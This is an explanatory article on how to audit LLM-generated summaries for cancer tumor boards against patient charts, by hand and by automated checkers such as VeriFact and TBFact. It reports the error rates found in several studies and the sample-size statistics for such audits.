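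Past operations need a similar check, since a biopsy can look like cancer surgery in a list of procedures. *When AI joins the table* (Dehdab, Afat and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of inventing an operation. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the letters that had referred 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma to the sarcoma board at Tübingen University Hospital in Germany. Soft tissue sarcomas are rare cancers that arise in fat, muscle and other connective tissue. The model had to extract the diagnosis, molecular findings and earlier treatment from each letter, then recommend treatment according to the German guideline. Two sarcoma specialists scored the output against the board's decisions and looked for false statements.

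In one case, the model recommended adjuvant radiotherapy, which is given after surgery, on the false premise that the patient had already had an operation. The treatment was neoadjuvant, meaning that it comes before surgery. The recommendation was consistent with the false premise, so a reader who did not know the patient would have had little reason to question it.

The specialists flagged four outputs. One included the false operation, one named the wrong genetic change, one recommended a PET-CT scan that the guideline does not support, and one misinterpreted tumor markers that doctors had ordered because of an earlier rectal cancer. Four in 138 is a low count, but the task was easier than summarizing a chart because a clinician had already selected the facts for each letter, and Dehdab and colleagues excluded cases with unstructured letters or insufficient data.

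The specialists also judged the order or timing of treatment inappropriate in 32 cases (23.2%). Dehdab and colleagues don't say how many of these errors came from misread facts and how many from poor judgment on correct facts. They also entered all the cases in a single chat, so details from one patient could have slipped into the output for another, but they did not test for this.

Their scoring guide gives another example of a past treatment that limits the next one. A model scores zero for patient context if it recommends more doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, to someone who has already reached the maximum lifetime dose. If such a patient's summary includes only "previously treated with doxorubicin", it omits the total dose received, which is needed to recognize this limit.

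Checking treatments against a database instead of the notes can mislead, because databases contain errors too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's readings of radiation oncology notes with routinely collected data and found that they matched in about 84% of cases. When the researchers reviewed the test data by hand, about 7.5% of the routine values did not match the reviewed ones. If a summary and a database field disagree, either could be wrong, so the mismatch is a reason to open the source document.

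### Biomarkers

The molecular report should give the gene, the exact variant and the specimen. "EGFR positive" is too vague to determine which use of osimertinib applies. In the invented lung cancer case, the summary listed an exon 19 deletion, which would have supported using the drug, but the patient actually had an exon 20 insertion, which fits none of the four uses.

The wrong genetic change in the sarcoma study was such an error. The letter documented MDM2 amplification (extra copies of the gene), but GPT-4o named a translocation, in which pieces of chromosomes change places. In tumors of fatty tissue, the two usually indicate different diseases. MDM2 amplification is typical of well-differentiated and dedifferentiated liposarcoma, while a translocation involving the gene DDIT3 is typical of myxoid liposarcoma. The difference can affect treatment. Dehdab and colleagues' scoring guide,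 for example, deducts a point for omitting radiotherapy before surgery for a large myxoid liposarcoma. They do not report which translocation the model named or whether the error changed its recommendation.

A missing result differs from a negative one because the laboratory may never have run the test, or the test may have failed. VISTA Architect found molecular results for only 794 of its 1,180 patients, and PD-L1 results for 671. Writing "no EGFR mutation" for a patient without results could discourage the board from ordering a test that could qualify the patient for a targeted drug.

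*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a planned study of prostate cancer imaging, allows the model that reads patients' records to answer "false" only where the text explicitly records absence. The study applies this rule to things such as other illnesses, but it works equally well for biomarkers.

Even an explicit negative result depends on what the laboratory tested. Tumors shed DNA into the blood, but sometimes too little to detect. MedsInfo's *Tagrisso PI*, the Australian product information for osimertinib, warns that a negative plasma test does not rule out a mutation and recommends a tissue test if possible. The FDA label gives similar advice. "EGFR negative in plasma" therefore does not settle whether the tumor has a mutation, though "EGFR negative in tumor tissue" may. It also matters which mutations the test covers, since a test for only exon 19 deletions and L858R cannot exclude an exon 20 insertion.

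### Dates

One event can have many dates in a chart. A biopsy has a collection date, a pathology report date, perhaps a later date for the genetic results, and the date of every note that mentions it. For a biomarker, the collection date often matters most. For example, the T790M mutation usually appears while a patient is taking an earlier-generation EGFR inhibitor. A specimen collected before that treatment is weak evidence of whether the tumor has T790M now, even if the laboratory issued its report last week.

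Start dates affect treatment when a drug has a time limit. Patients take adjuvant osimertinib for at most three years. If a summary uses the date of a note written a year after the first dose as the start date, a doctor who relies on it could continue the drug a year too long.

The VISTA Architect software combines repeated mentions of an event into one timeline entry, with separate dates for when it happened and when the chart first documented it. A later version also compared the timeline with the scan dates in the hospital's structured data. If the timeline had no scan within three days of a scan date in the hospital data, a model checked whether the scan had taken place.

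*CONTEXT-PCa* instructs its model to return nothing when a record gives only part of a date. This suits a research database with fixed fields, but a summary can include the partial date, such as "March 2024". Writing "1 March 2024" would add a day that is not in the chart.

"Last CT on 14 August" means that the patient had a scan that day and has had none since. A scan report proves that the scan took place, but ruling out a later one requires searching the whole chart, including records from other hospitals. In Kiiskinen and colleagues' example of another invented patient, the software reported an August 2025 scan from the patient's own hospital but missed a November scan from another hospital, which was also in the uploaded records. A board that relied on the August scan could miss three months of tumor growth.

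### VISTA Architect on 1,180 patients

Kiiskinen and colleagues tested how often their software got such facts right, using the charts of 1,180 patients whose cases went to Stanford's thoracic tumor boards between 2020 and 2025. About 82% of the patients had non-small cell lung cancer. GPT-4.1 extracted events from sections of each chart, and GPT-5 then compiled values for 15 variables that the boards use. A separate run of GPT-5 graded these values against the chart as it stood at the time of the board.

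The judge marked 17,063 of 17,700 values (96.4%) correct. The other 637 amount to about one error for every two patients. Date of birth and sex were always right, as expected, because hospital databases store both in fixed fields. Excluding those two fields, 95.85% of values were correct.

Kiiskinen and colleagues also compared VISTA with simple retrieval on 30 of the patients. For each variable, a keyword search selected up to 20 chart entries that shared words with a question, and GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 answered from those entries alone. The table gives the percentage of values that the judge marked correct.

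| Variable | VISTA, 1,180 patients | VISTA, 30 patients | Retrieval with GPT-4.1, 30 patients | Retrieval with GPT-5, 30 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last CT | 92.1 | 96.7 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Allergies | 94.8 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| Lymph node involvement | 94.8 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Metastasis | 95.0 | 96.7 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Side effects and other illnesses | 95.0 | 96.7 | 30.0 | 63.3 |
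| Previous surgery | 95.2 | 96.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Diagnosis | 95.3 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Genetic tests | 95.4 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Current drug therapy | 95.5 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| Smoking | 97.8 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| Histology | 97.8 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Physical fitness (ECOG score) | 98.1 | 96.7 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Radiation | 99.1 | 100.0 | 73.3 | 33.3 |
| Date of birth | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
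| Sex | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| All variables | 96.4 | 96.9 | 66.7 | 66.9 |

The date of the last CT was the weakest variable, with about 93 of the 637 errors. Some of these came from confusing scans at Stanford with scans elsewhere, and others from confusing a PET-CT with an ordinary CT. Errors about surgery often involved borderline procedures, such as a biopsy through small chest incisions that the software counted as removal of a cancer. Metastasis errors arose when a scan was suspicious but the finding was unconfirmed. Information on allergies and current drugs was scattered across the chart. Kiiskinen and colleagues describe these patterns but do not count how many errors each one caused.

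Simple retrieval did worst on facts that require combining entries from different times. Both models got metastasis right for about half of patients and previous surgery right for only 36.7%, compared with 96.7% for VISTA. Kiiskinen and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to reconcile several mentions over time. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because retrieval did well on lymph node status, which can change, yet found the patient's fixed date of birth in at most 60% of cases.

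Part of the gap reflects a weak search, which only matched words and gave the models at most 4,096 tokens each time. Kiiskinen and colleagues call the comparison coarse and do not present it as a test against a well-tuned retrieval system. The models also had instructions to answer "Unknown" if the excerpts lacked the information, so some of their errors may have been missing answers rather than false statements, which are more dangerous in a summary.

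### How far to trust the judge

Kiiskinen and colleagues estimate that a clinician needs 40 to 60 minutes per patient to establish the correct values. Doing this for the whole group would take roughly 800 to 1,200 hours, so an LLM judge was the practical choice. But several features of the grading may have inflated the score.

GPT-5 both compiled the values and graded them. If it tends to misread a certain phrase, it may make the same mistake in both roles. Kiiskinen and colleagues argue that coincidental agreement of this kind is negligible across 1,180 patients, and that giving the two roles different inputs and instructions reduces the risk of shared bias. A large sample reduces the effect of random errors, but not of mistakes the model makes consistently.

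The judge also saw only the patient's basic details, the dates of operations and the last 120,000 characters of each record. An older genetic report could lie outside that window, so the judge was instructed not to penalize correct genetic results that it could not see, but to penalize invented ones. Without the report, it could not reliably tell the two apart, so the 95.4% for genetic tests may include some fabrications.

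Some rules were lenient. The judge accepted "suspected" for metastasis when the evidence was suggestive, which is reasonable. But according to the paper's methods section, metastasis also counted as correct when imaging suggested it and pathology had not confirmed it, so the 95.0% for metastasis is weak evidence about whether certainty was overstated. For some variables, the judge accepted "no" when the chart didn't mention them, contrary to the rule in *CONTEXT-PCa*. The rules for surgery were also inconsistent, since the methods section includes old operations unrelated to cancer, while the judge's instructions cover only removal of the current cancer.

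A clinician checked 480 of the judge's decisions on the same 30 patients used in the retrieval comparison. These included decisions on a 16th variable, resuscitation orders, which the main results exclude. The clinician agreed with 95.4% of the decisions, was uncertain about 4.6% and disagreed with none. This is good evidence that the judge rarely makes obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence that it catches errors, because the sample contained only six extraction failures. The judge caught all six, but a judge that misses one error in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. The scores by variable for these patients also imply 14 wrong values rather than six, and Kiiskinen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

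The 15 variables also omit facts that matter for treatment, such as past drug therapy, which determines whether a patient with T790M qualifies for osimertinib. The only dates scored separately are the date of birth and the date of the last CT. Kiiskinen and colleagues leave it to future work to check the timeline's other dates against human-reviewed charts.

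## Checking a summary against the chart by hand

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of a clinician who has read the chart. The clinician has to check each claim, because someone who only forms a general impression can miss an obvious contradiction. In an example from Yim and colleagues, an oncologist wrote a reference summary for a man with lung cancer and also rated a summary of the same case by Gemini, a Google model. The oncologist's summary mentions a biopsy of the right upper lobe, while Gemini's places the cancer in the left upper lobe, yet the oncologist gave Gemini 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Unless the man had disease in both lungs, one of the summaries is wrong, and a reader would need the chart to tell which.

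A full check has eight steps:

1. Freeze the chart at the date of the summary.
2. Before reading the summary, list the facts it should contain.
3. Split the summary into claims.
4. Trace each claim to the document that first recorded the fact.
5. Write down the verdict and the source.
6. Compare the summary with the list from step 2 to find omissions.
7. Have a second reviewer do the same work independently.
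8. Settle the disagreements.

### Freezing the chart

A later biopsy report can make a lucky guess look like a supported claim, or make a good summary look incomplete. Tumor boards add another risk because their conclusions soon enter the chart. For patients at University Hospital Essen in Germany, Yim and colleagues kept only notes dated before the board's report. They also removed patient-history entries that had the same date as the report and read like board recommendations. Kiiskinen and colleagues ended each record on the day before the meeting.

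Reviewers should go by the date each document became available in the chart. If another hospital scanned the patient in March but its report arrived in May, a summary written in April could not have included the result. The reviewer should note the gap in the chart but not count the missing result as an omission. The same applies to pathology reports, because an addendum may have arrived after the summary was written. Saving a list of the documents available at the cutoff lets a second reviewer work from the same ones.

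### Tracing claims to their sources

When reviewers split a sentence into claims to check, they can easily overlook the reason it gives. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, gives an example. An AI summary reported a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but the full record showed that the patient had tolerated the starting dose and that nobody had repeated the blood test for diabetes control. A reviewer who checked only the dose would have passed the sentence. In an oncology summary, "stopped pembrolizumab because of pneumonitis" needs a source for the drug, the date it was stopped, the pneumonitis, and the pneumonitis being the reason for stopping.

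How much of the chart a reviewer has to search depends on the claim. Kiiskinen and colleagues separate facts that a reader has to collect from the whole record, such as allergies and past operations, from facts about the patient's current state, such as metastasis and current drug treatment. A childhood operation may appear only in the free text of one old note. To check a current drug, the reviewer can work backward from the cutoff to the latest entry that shows whether the patient is taking it.

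If the original document is missing and the claim appears only in later notes, the reviewer can mark it "second-hand". Ten notes that contain the same copied sentence count as one source.

Reviewers need to decide how to treat inferences before they start, and count them separately. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters called one diagnosis a hallucination because the model had inferred it from a patient's cirrhosis and altered mental state. Several times, the model also listed a drug as given when the physician had only considered it or had it ready. A single count would mix debatable inferences with false records of treatment.

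For each claim, the reviewer should record the verdict, the kind of error, the document, its date and the exact words that decided the verdict. If they find no source for a claim, they should also list the documents they checked and the search terms they used, so that a second reviewer can judge how thorough the search was.

### Looking for omissions

The list of needed facts works best if the reviewer writes it before opening the summary, because a fluent summary can seem complete even when it leaves some of them out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) uses a similar approach to evaluate hospital discharge summaries. Clinicians define the most important facts in each case, and graders then check whether the summary includes them. The study tested its automated graders against the majority vote of seven physicians.

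The result depends on who writes the list. Yim and colleagues found that oncologists at one cancer center differed widely in how much detail they wanted in the description and history, and in how many items they wanted in the supporting data. The question for the board can narrow the choice. If the board is deciding whether to operate, for example, lung function belongs on the list. Two clinicians can also write separate lists and agree on a final one before either sees the summary.

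### The hand-grading protocol of Yim and colleagues

Yim and colleagues compared models from the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen families on five datasets. Four included case summaries, and the fifth tested only whether models could predict a board's recommendation.

| Source of cases | Cancers | Cases | Summaries rated | Facts graded by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote molecular tumor board, United States, 2019–2023 | Mixed | 37 | Yes | Yes |
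| Regional US cancer center, 2014–2025 | Breast and lung | 154 | Yes | No |
| Stanford thoracic tumor board, 2025 | Thoracic | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| University Hospital Essen, from 2024 | Skin | 2,182 | Melanoma sample only | No |
| University of Washington, 2015–2018 | Lymphoma and prostate | 83 | No | No |

A molecular tumor board focuses on the genetic features of tumors. Medical oncologists rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on completeness, factual accuracy, relevance and overall quality. Thirteen oncologists, in varying pairs, rated the summaries for the regional center, and one rated the Essen sample. Across all tasks, the study collected about 13,000 human judgments.

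For the molecular and Stanford datasets, experts also graded individual facts. They started from a reference summary and divided each fact in it into a mention and its attributes. The mention is the event or finding, such as a systemic treatment, a stage or a scan. The attributes are details such as its time, its place in the body and whether the text negates it. In "CT of the chest in May", the CT is the mention, and the chest and May are attributes.

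The graders marked whether each mention and attribute appeared in the model's summary. A fact scored one point if the mention and all its attributes were right, half a point if only the mention was right, and zero otherwise. Recall was the total score divided by the number of facts in the reference.

A model's summary may also contain facts that the reference lacks. The graders listed these and could check them against the patient's notes. They labeled true additions critical or noncritical, and rated the potential harm of hallucinated ones as minimal, medium or severe. For precision, a true addition earned one point and a hallucination earned none, and the total was divided by the number of facts in the model's summary. This avoids penalizing a model for correct details that the oncologist left out. TBFact, the study's automated metric, uses the same division into mentions and attributes.

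The half points are less satisfactory. In the invented lung cancer case, the summary gave the wrong EGFR variant and a treatment start date that was a week too early. If both count as attributes, the summary loses half a point for each mistake, although the variant determines which drugs might work and the one-week error probably changes nothing. The harm grades do not correct for this, because graders applied them only to hallucinated additions. A hospital that adopts the protocol should grade the harm of every unsupported claim, including a wrong detail of a real event, and define each grade in writing.

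### What the agreement figures mean

To measure consistency, Yim and colleagues gave the same facts to different graders. Agreement was 0.841 for mentions and 0.868 for attributes on the F1 scale, where 1 means that the graders made identical choices. F1 is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it can also compare two people if one of them serves as the standard. As *Social tagging in the life sciences* explains, it then equals a measure called positive specific agreement:

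F1 = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

Here, a is the number of items that both graders marked as present, b the number that only the first marked, and c the number that only the second marked. If each grader marked 100 mentions as present and 84 of those were the same, each would have marked 16 that the other did not, and F1 would be 0.84.

This is good agreement for clinical text, but F1 does not correct for chance. Two graders who each marked a random 84% of mentions as present would also average about 0.84. The figure is more impressive for summaries that lack many of the reference facts than for those that contain nearly all of them. Recall was about 0.45 on the molecular dataset and above 0.9 on Stanford's, but Yim and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each dataset.

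The figures also cover only facts from the reference, so they do not show whether graders agreed on hallucinations. For these, Yim and colleagues compared the graders' totals, which differed by 7% of the number of rubric facts for hallucinations and by 8% for added facts overall. The average case had 17 facts in the rubric, or 33 with the additions, so a 7% difference is roughly one or two hallucinations per case, which is large if a summary has only a few. Graders with equal counts may also have found different hallucinations.

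### The second reviewer

One careful specialist can miss many errors. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study in which oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors that researchers had planted in simulated discharge summaries. Two such reviewers would together find about 73% if they missed errors independently. The real gain is probably smaller, because specialists often have trouble seeing the same errors.

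The second reviewer should have the frozen chart and the list of claims but not the first reviewer's verdicts. If the audit compares machine-written summaries with clinicians' summaries, neither reviewer should know which is which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a Dutch hospital where two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair of summaries for 292 cases, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians worked from written definitions but had no joint practice session. Practicing together on a few summaries outside the sample can show early on whether two reviewers read the same rule differently.

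*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety evaluation of language models for molecular tumor boards, had two oncologists label 50 cases as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. One matched the study's reference labels in all 50 cases. The other matched 34, for a chance-corrected agreement of 0.553, which the study calls moderate. This second oncologist matched the reference label on 19 of the 20 unsupported cases but on only 1 of the 10 with insufficient information. The study suggests the two may have disagreed because one applied the written definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice.

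When two reviewers disagree, they should first compare sources, because often one has found an entry that settles the matter and the other has missed it. If both have read the same entry and still disagree, the rule is unclear. They should then clarify it in writing and apply the new wording to the claims they have already judged, so that the whole audit uses one standard. A third reviewer can decide any remaining disagreements. The original verdicts should stay on file, because agreement calculated after discussion overstates how often the reviewers agreed independently.

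### Conflicting entries and outside records

Some entries that seem to conflict describe different things. Two biopsies may come from different tumors, or a later scan may have resolved an earlier suspicion. Under Kiiskinen and colleagues' grading rules, "no metastasis" is correct if follow-up imaging resolved the initial concern about metastasis. If the entries do describe the same thing, the original report or its latest correction normally takes precedence, however many notes repeat the other version.

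If the conflict remains, the reviewer should record both entries and tell the treating team, since the next person who reads the chart will face the same conflict. A summary is supported if it describes the disagreement, but presenting either version as settled overstates the certainty.

Outside records cause a different problem, because the document needed to check a claim may not be in the file. Kiiskinen and colleagues acknowledge that their data exports may lack outside laboratory results and notes shared through Care Everywhere, Epic's record exchange between hospitals. They argue that the record up to the day before the meeting must at least have been enough for the board to proceed. This offers little reassurance, because the clinicians at the meeting could have opened outside records that the export lacked. Where possible, a reviewer should use the hospital's live record system, including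 scanned documents and shared records, and apply the cutoff date there.

Suppose a local oncologist's note states that an outside laboratory found an EGFR exon 19 deletion, but the laboratory report is missing. The claim has second-hand support, and the reviewer should request the report before anyone uses the claim to choose a drug. Auditors can calculate precision twice, once counting second-hand claims as supported and once counting them as unsupported. A wide gap would mean that the audit's result depends heavily on missing documents.

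### How many claims and patients to check

A sample without errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the statistics for surgeons who report operations without complications. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is:

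p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch and colleagues recommend this shortcut, called the rule of three, for samples larger than 30. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 independent claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. The limit is 3% for 100 claims and 0.3% for 1,000. A single error among 300 claims raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If a reviewer catches only 47.8% of them, as the specialists did with the planted errors, finding none in 300 claims is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

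The claims also have to be independent, and claims about one patient rarely are. If a pathology report is missing from the model's input, the tumor type, stage and biomarkers may all be wrong. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all members of a group are identical and checking more than one adds nothing. In that case, an audit of 300 claims from 15 patients would have an effective sample size of 15.

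Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the sample an audit needs:

design effect = 1 + ICC × (m − 1)

Here, m is the number of claims per patient, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike claims from the same patient are, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies the formula to a trial of electrodes implanted in patients. With 10 electrodes per patient and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so a group needs 90 electrodes instead of the 32 it would need if they were independent.

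The table shows the highest error rate compatible with finding no errors in 300 claims, calculated with the rule of three and the design effect. The correlations are assumed for illustration, and the limits are approximate.

| How the 300 claims are spread | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 patients, 20 claims each | 1.0% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 60 patients, 5 claims each | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
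| 100 patients, 3 claims each | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Spreading the claims over more patients gives a tighter limit but takes longer, because most of the work is reading the chart. Kiiskinen and colleagues' estimate of 40 to 60 minutes per patient covers only a fixed set of variables, and a free-text summary with many dates and reasons could take longer. Once a reviewer has read a chart, checking all 20 claims in the summary takes little more time than checking three.

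A practical audit takes a random sample of patients and checks every claim in their summaries. If the auditors check 100 patients with 20 claims each and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.4% of claims if errors within a summary have a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7% if the correlation is 0.2. The auditors can also count summaries instead of claims, which avoids having to guess the correlation. If none of the 100 summaries contains a severe error, up to about 3% of all such summaries still could.

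At 40 to 60 minutes per chart, one reviewer would need 67 to 100 hours for the 100 patients, and two would need 133 to 200. If the hospital doesn't have that much reviewer time, the second reviewer can check a random 30, for a total of 87 to 130 hours. These 30 should include summaries in which the first reviewer found nothing wrong, because only a second reading of those can show how many errors the first reviewer missed.

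## Checking a summary by machine

Checking 100 patients' summaries by hand takes a reviewer about two working weeks, so a hospital can audit only a sample this way. Software can check every summary, but it also makes mistakes, so a hospital that relies on it needs to know how often it misses wrong claims and flags right ones.

### Why counting shared words fails

The oldest automatic scores compare a generated summary with a reference summary by counting the words they share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many words and short phrases of the generated text also appear in the reference. ROUGE usually measures how much of the reference appears in the generated text. Both give a gene name the same weight as any other word.

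Suppose the reference summary contains the sentence "Genetic testing of the tumor found an EGFR exon 20 insertion". The table compares three possible versions of it.

| Generated sentence | Correct? | Its words found in the reference | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing of the tumor found an EGFR exon 19 insertion | No, wrong exon | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Genetic testing of the tumor found an ERBB2 exon 20 insertion | No, wrong gene | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
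| Sequencing showed EGFR exon 20 insertion | Yes | 4 of 6 | 4 of 11 |

The two false sentences score far higher than the true one. In a 200-word summary, one wrong digit would change the share of matching words by only half a percentage point. A newer score, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it handles synonyms better. But "19" and "20" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar representations. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that all three kinds of score often miss clinical nuance.

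### The common method

Newer checkers compare claims instead of words. Most of them work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims.
2. For each claim, a search finds the chart passages most likely to bear on it.
3. An LLM judge reads the claim with those passages and decides whether they support it.
4. The software combines the verdicts into a score and lists the claims that failed.

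Any of these steps can go wrong. Chung and colleagues describe an error in the first step, where a summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The model combined the two into the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection. The search can miss the relevant passage, which makes a true claim look unsupported, or find an old note but miss the later correction, which makes an outdated claim look supported. The final score can also hide a serious error, because a summary with 50 claims still scores 98% if its only unsupported claim names the wrong gene.

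### VeriFact

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, applies this method to accounts of hospital stays. It cuts the text into chunks of about 100 words, then uses a language model to rewrite each chunk as statements, each with one subject, one predicate and one object. The opening sentence of one summary described a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection, his three symptoms and four earlier illnesses. VeriFact split this into nine claims, such as "The patient presented with vomiting."

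Putting claims into this fixed structure makes them easier to check. When Chung and colleagues used ordinary sentences from doctors' summaries, 19.8% were not checkable statements, compared with 0.4% of the claims the model had extracted from the same summaries. Many of the uncheckable sentences were fragments or too vague, and some were instructions or questions.

VeriFact also splits the entire chart into statements of this kind and stores them in a database as facts. The judge therefore receives extracted facts, with the type of note each came from and usually its date, but not the original passages. This is a risk in oncology because the judge could not detect a missing hedge if the extraction turned "suspicious for metastasis" into "the patient has a metastasis".

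To find evidence for a claim, VeriFact can search by meaning alone or by meaning and exact words together. In the most elaborate version, another model then sorts the results by relevance. The number of facts passed to the judge mattered most. In the best setup for single claims, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 70.9% of verdicts when the judge was given 5 facts, and on 88.8% when it was given 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, but hardware prevented Chung and colleagues from trying more. Limiting the search to the current hospital stay reduced agreement from 88.8% to 83.6%, and a similar limit could do more harm with a long cancer chart.

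The judge in the original experiments was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. It was instructed to mark each claim Supported, Not Supported (contradicted or only partly backed) or Not Addressed (absent from the facts), and to give a reason.

The instructions also contain worked examples, which in effect set how much inference the judge may accept. In one, "severe cardiac disease" counts as supported for a patient whose heart pumps out only 23% of its blood with each beat. In another, the claim that a patient has poorly controlled diabetes counts as unsupported because her hemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 6.8%. That verdict is defensible, but the explanation given is that 6.8% is normal, although doctors usually diagnose diabetes from 6.5%. A hospital that adopts a checker should have a clinician read its instructions.

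For the man with the bile duct infection, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 claims Supported, 2 Not Supported and 1 Not Addressed. One of the other three claims linked his septic shock to his intubation without support. Another listed cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, but the retrieved facts included only other heart problems, though extensive ones. The third was about the vomiting. A clinician could start with these three claims and read the reason for each verdict.

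Someone needs to read the judge's reasons, because small changes to the input can reverse its verdict. In another case from Chung and colleagues, the claim was that a patient became confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. A nurse had recorded the switch, but doctors' notes attributed the confusion to an infection. The judge's verdict was Not Supported when the facts were sorted by relevance, but Supported when the same seven facts were in date order. Sorting made only a small difference to average agreement across the whole dataset, but a reader who depends on one verdict could still be misled. Oncology summaries often contain similar claims about causes, such as that a drug was stopped because of a side effect.

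### What 93.2% agreement means

*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset behind VeriFact's main result. The dataset covers 100 patients from a Boston hospital's intensive care database, with records from 2001 to 2012. Each patient has two accounts of the same hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one by a Llama model. The researchers split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into single claims, for a total of 13,070 statements.

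Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's notes, and the majority verdict became the standard. If all three gave different verdicts, two more clinicians judged the statement, and any remaining disagreement went to a group discussion. The 25 clinicians who did the first round did not know whether a doctor or a model had written the text.

The final paper appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' verdicts 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The researchers took this to mean that automated checking can be more consistent than manual review.

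The comparison is less favorable to VeriFact than it looks. The preprint gives separate figures for sentences and single claims, both from summaries written by the model:

| Unit | VeriFact and the clinicians' standard | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The preprint's headline set 92.7% for sentences against 88.5% for single claims. On single claims alone, the difference almost disappears.

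There is also a statistical reason to expect a gap: VeriFact's verdicts were compared with a majority, which cancels out some individual mistakes, whereas the clinicians were compared with one another. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and each clinician independently gets 93.9% of them right. Two such clinicians would agree on about 88.5% of claims, but one of them would agree with the majority of three others on about 93%. On these assumptions, VeriFact's 93.2% means it did about as well as one ordinary clinician. Software that does this well and can check every summary would still be useful, but the result would not show that it is better than a clinician.

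Agreement was much lower for the doctors' own accounts. VeriFact matched the standard on 64.9% of single claims from these accounts, or 79.2% when the researchers merged Not Supported and Not Addressed into one verdict. VeriFact often chose Not Supported where the clinicians chose Not Addressed, so its labels don't reliably separate contradictions from fabrications. Doctors also knew things from the bedside and from notes missing from the database, which VeriFact could not check. The same problem could arise when a clinician edits a machine-written draft and adds something the patient said.

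None of these tests involved oncology summaries. The patients' hospital stays averaged about eight days, and the median patient had 25 notes. A tumor board summary may cover years of treatment at several hospitals, with gene variants and lines of therapy that rarely come up in an intensive care stay. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact to perform similarly on other hospitals' records, but they acknowledge that they tested summaries from only one model and one dataset, with fixed instructions, as CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* reports. A cancer center would need to test the checker on its own charts before relying on the 93.2% figure.

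The August 2026 version of the dataset includes verdicts from several judge models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, along with the facts each judge received. Researchers can therefore check whether a wrong verdict came from a poor search or a misreading of the right evidence.

### TBFact

TBFact is a metric that Microsoft researchers designed for tumor board summaries. In its original form, it compares a generated summary with a reference summary by a clinician. Blondeel and colleagues describe four stages:

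1. A language model extracts factual claims from both summaries.
2. It grades each claim as high, medium or low in importance to the board.
3. It checks each claim against the other summary and marks it as fully, partly or not entailed.
4. It labels the shortfalls as omissions if they come from the reference, or as unsupported claims if they come from the generated summary.

A fully entailed claim earns one point and a partly entailed claim earns half. The scores are:

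TBFact precision = points earned by the generated summary's facts ÷ number of facts in the generated summary

TBFact recall = points earned by the reference summary's facts ÷ number of facts in the reference summary

TBFact F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The later version by Yim and colleagues uses the mentions, attributes and half-point rule from their hand grading. The judge labels each part of a fact as entailed, contradicted, relevant but not supported, or otherwise unsupported. A fact earns half a point if its mention is entailed but an attribute fails.

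Half a point can therefore mean either that the reference omits some details or that the summary contradicts it. In an example from Blondeel and colleagues, a summary listed several laboratory findings for a patient with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The reference confirmed two of them but did not mention the others, so the claim was only partly entailed, although every finding may have been correct. Under the later rule, a fact also gets half a point when one of its attributes directly contradicts the reference. Only the judge's labels distinguish the two cases, since both get the same score.

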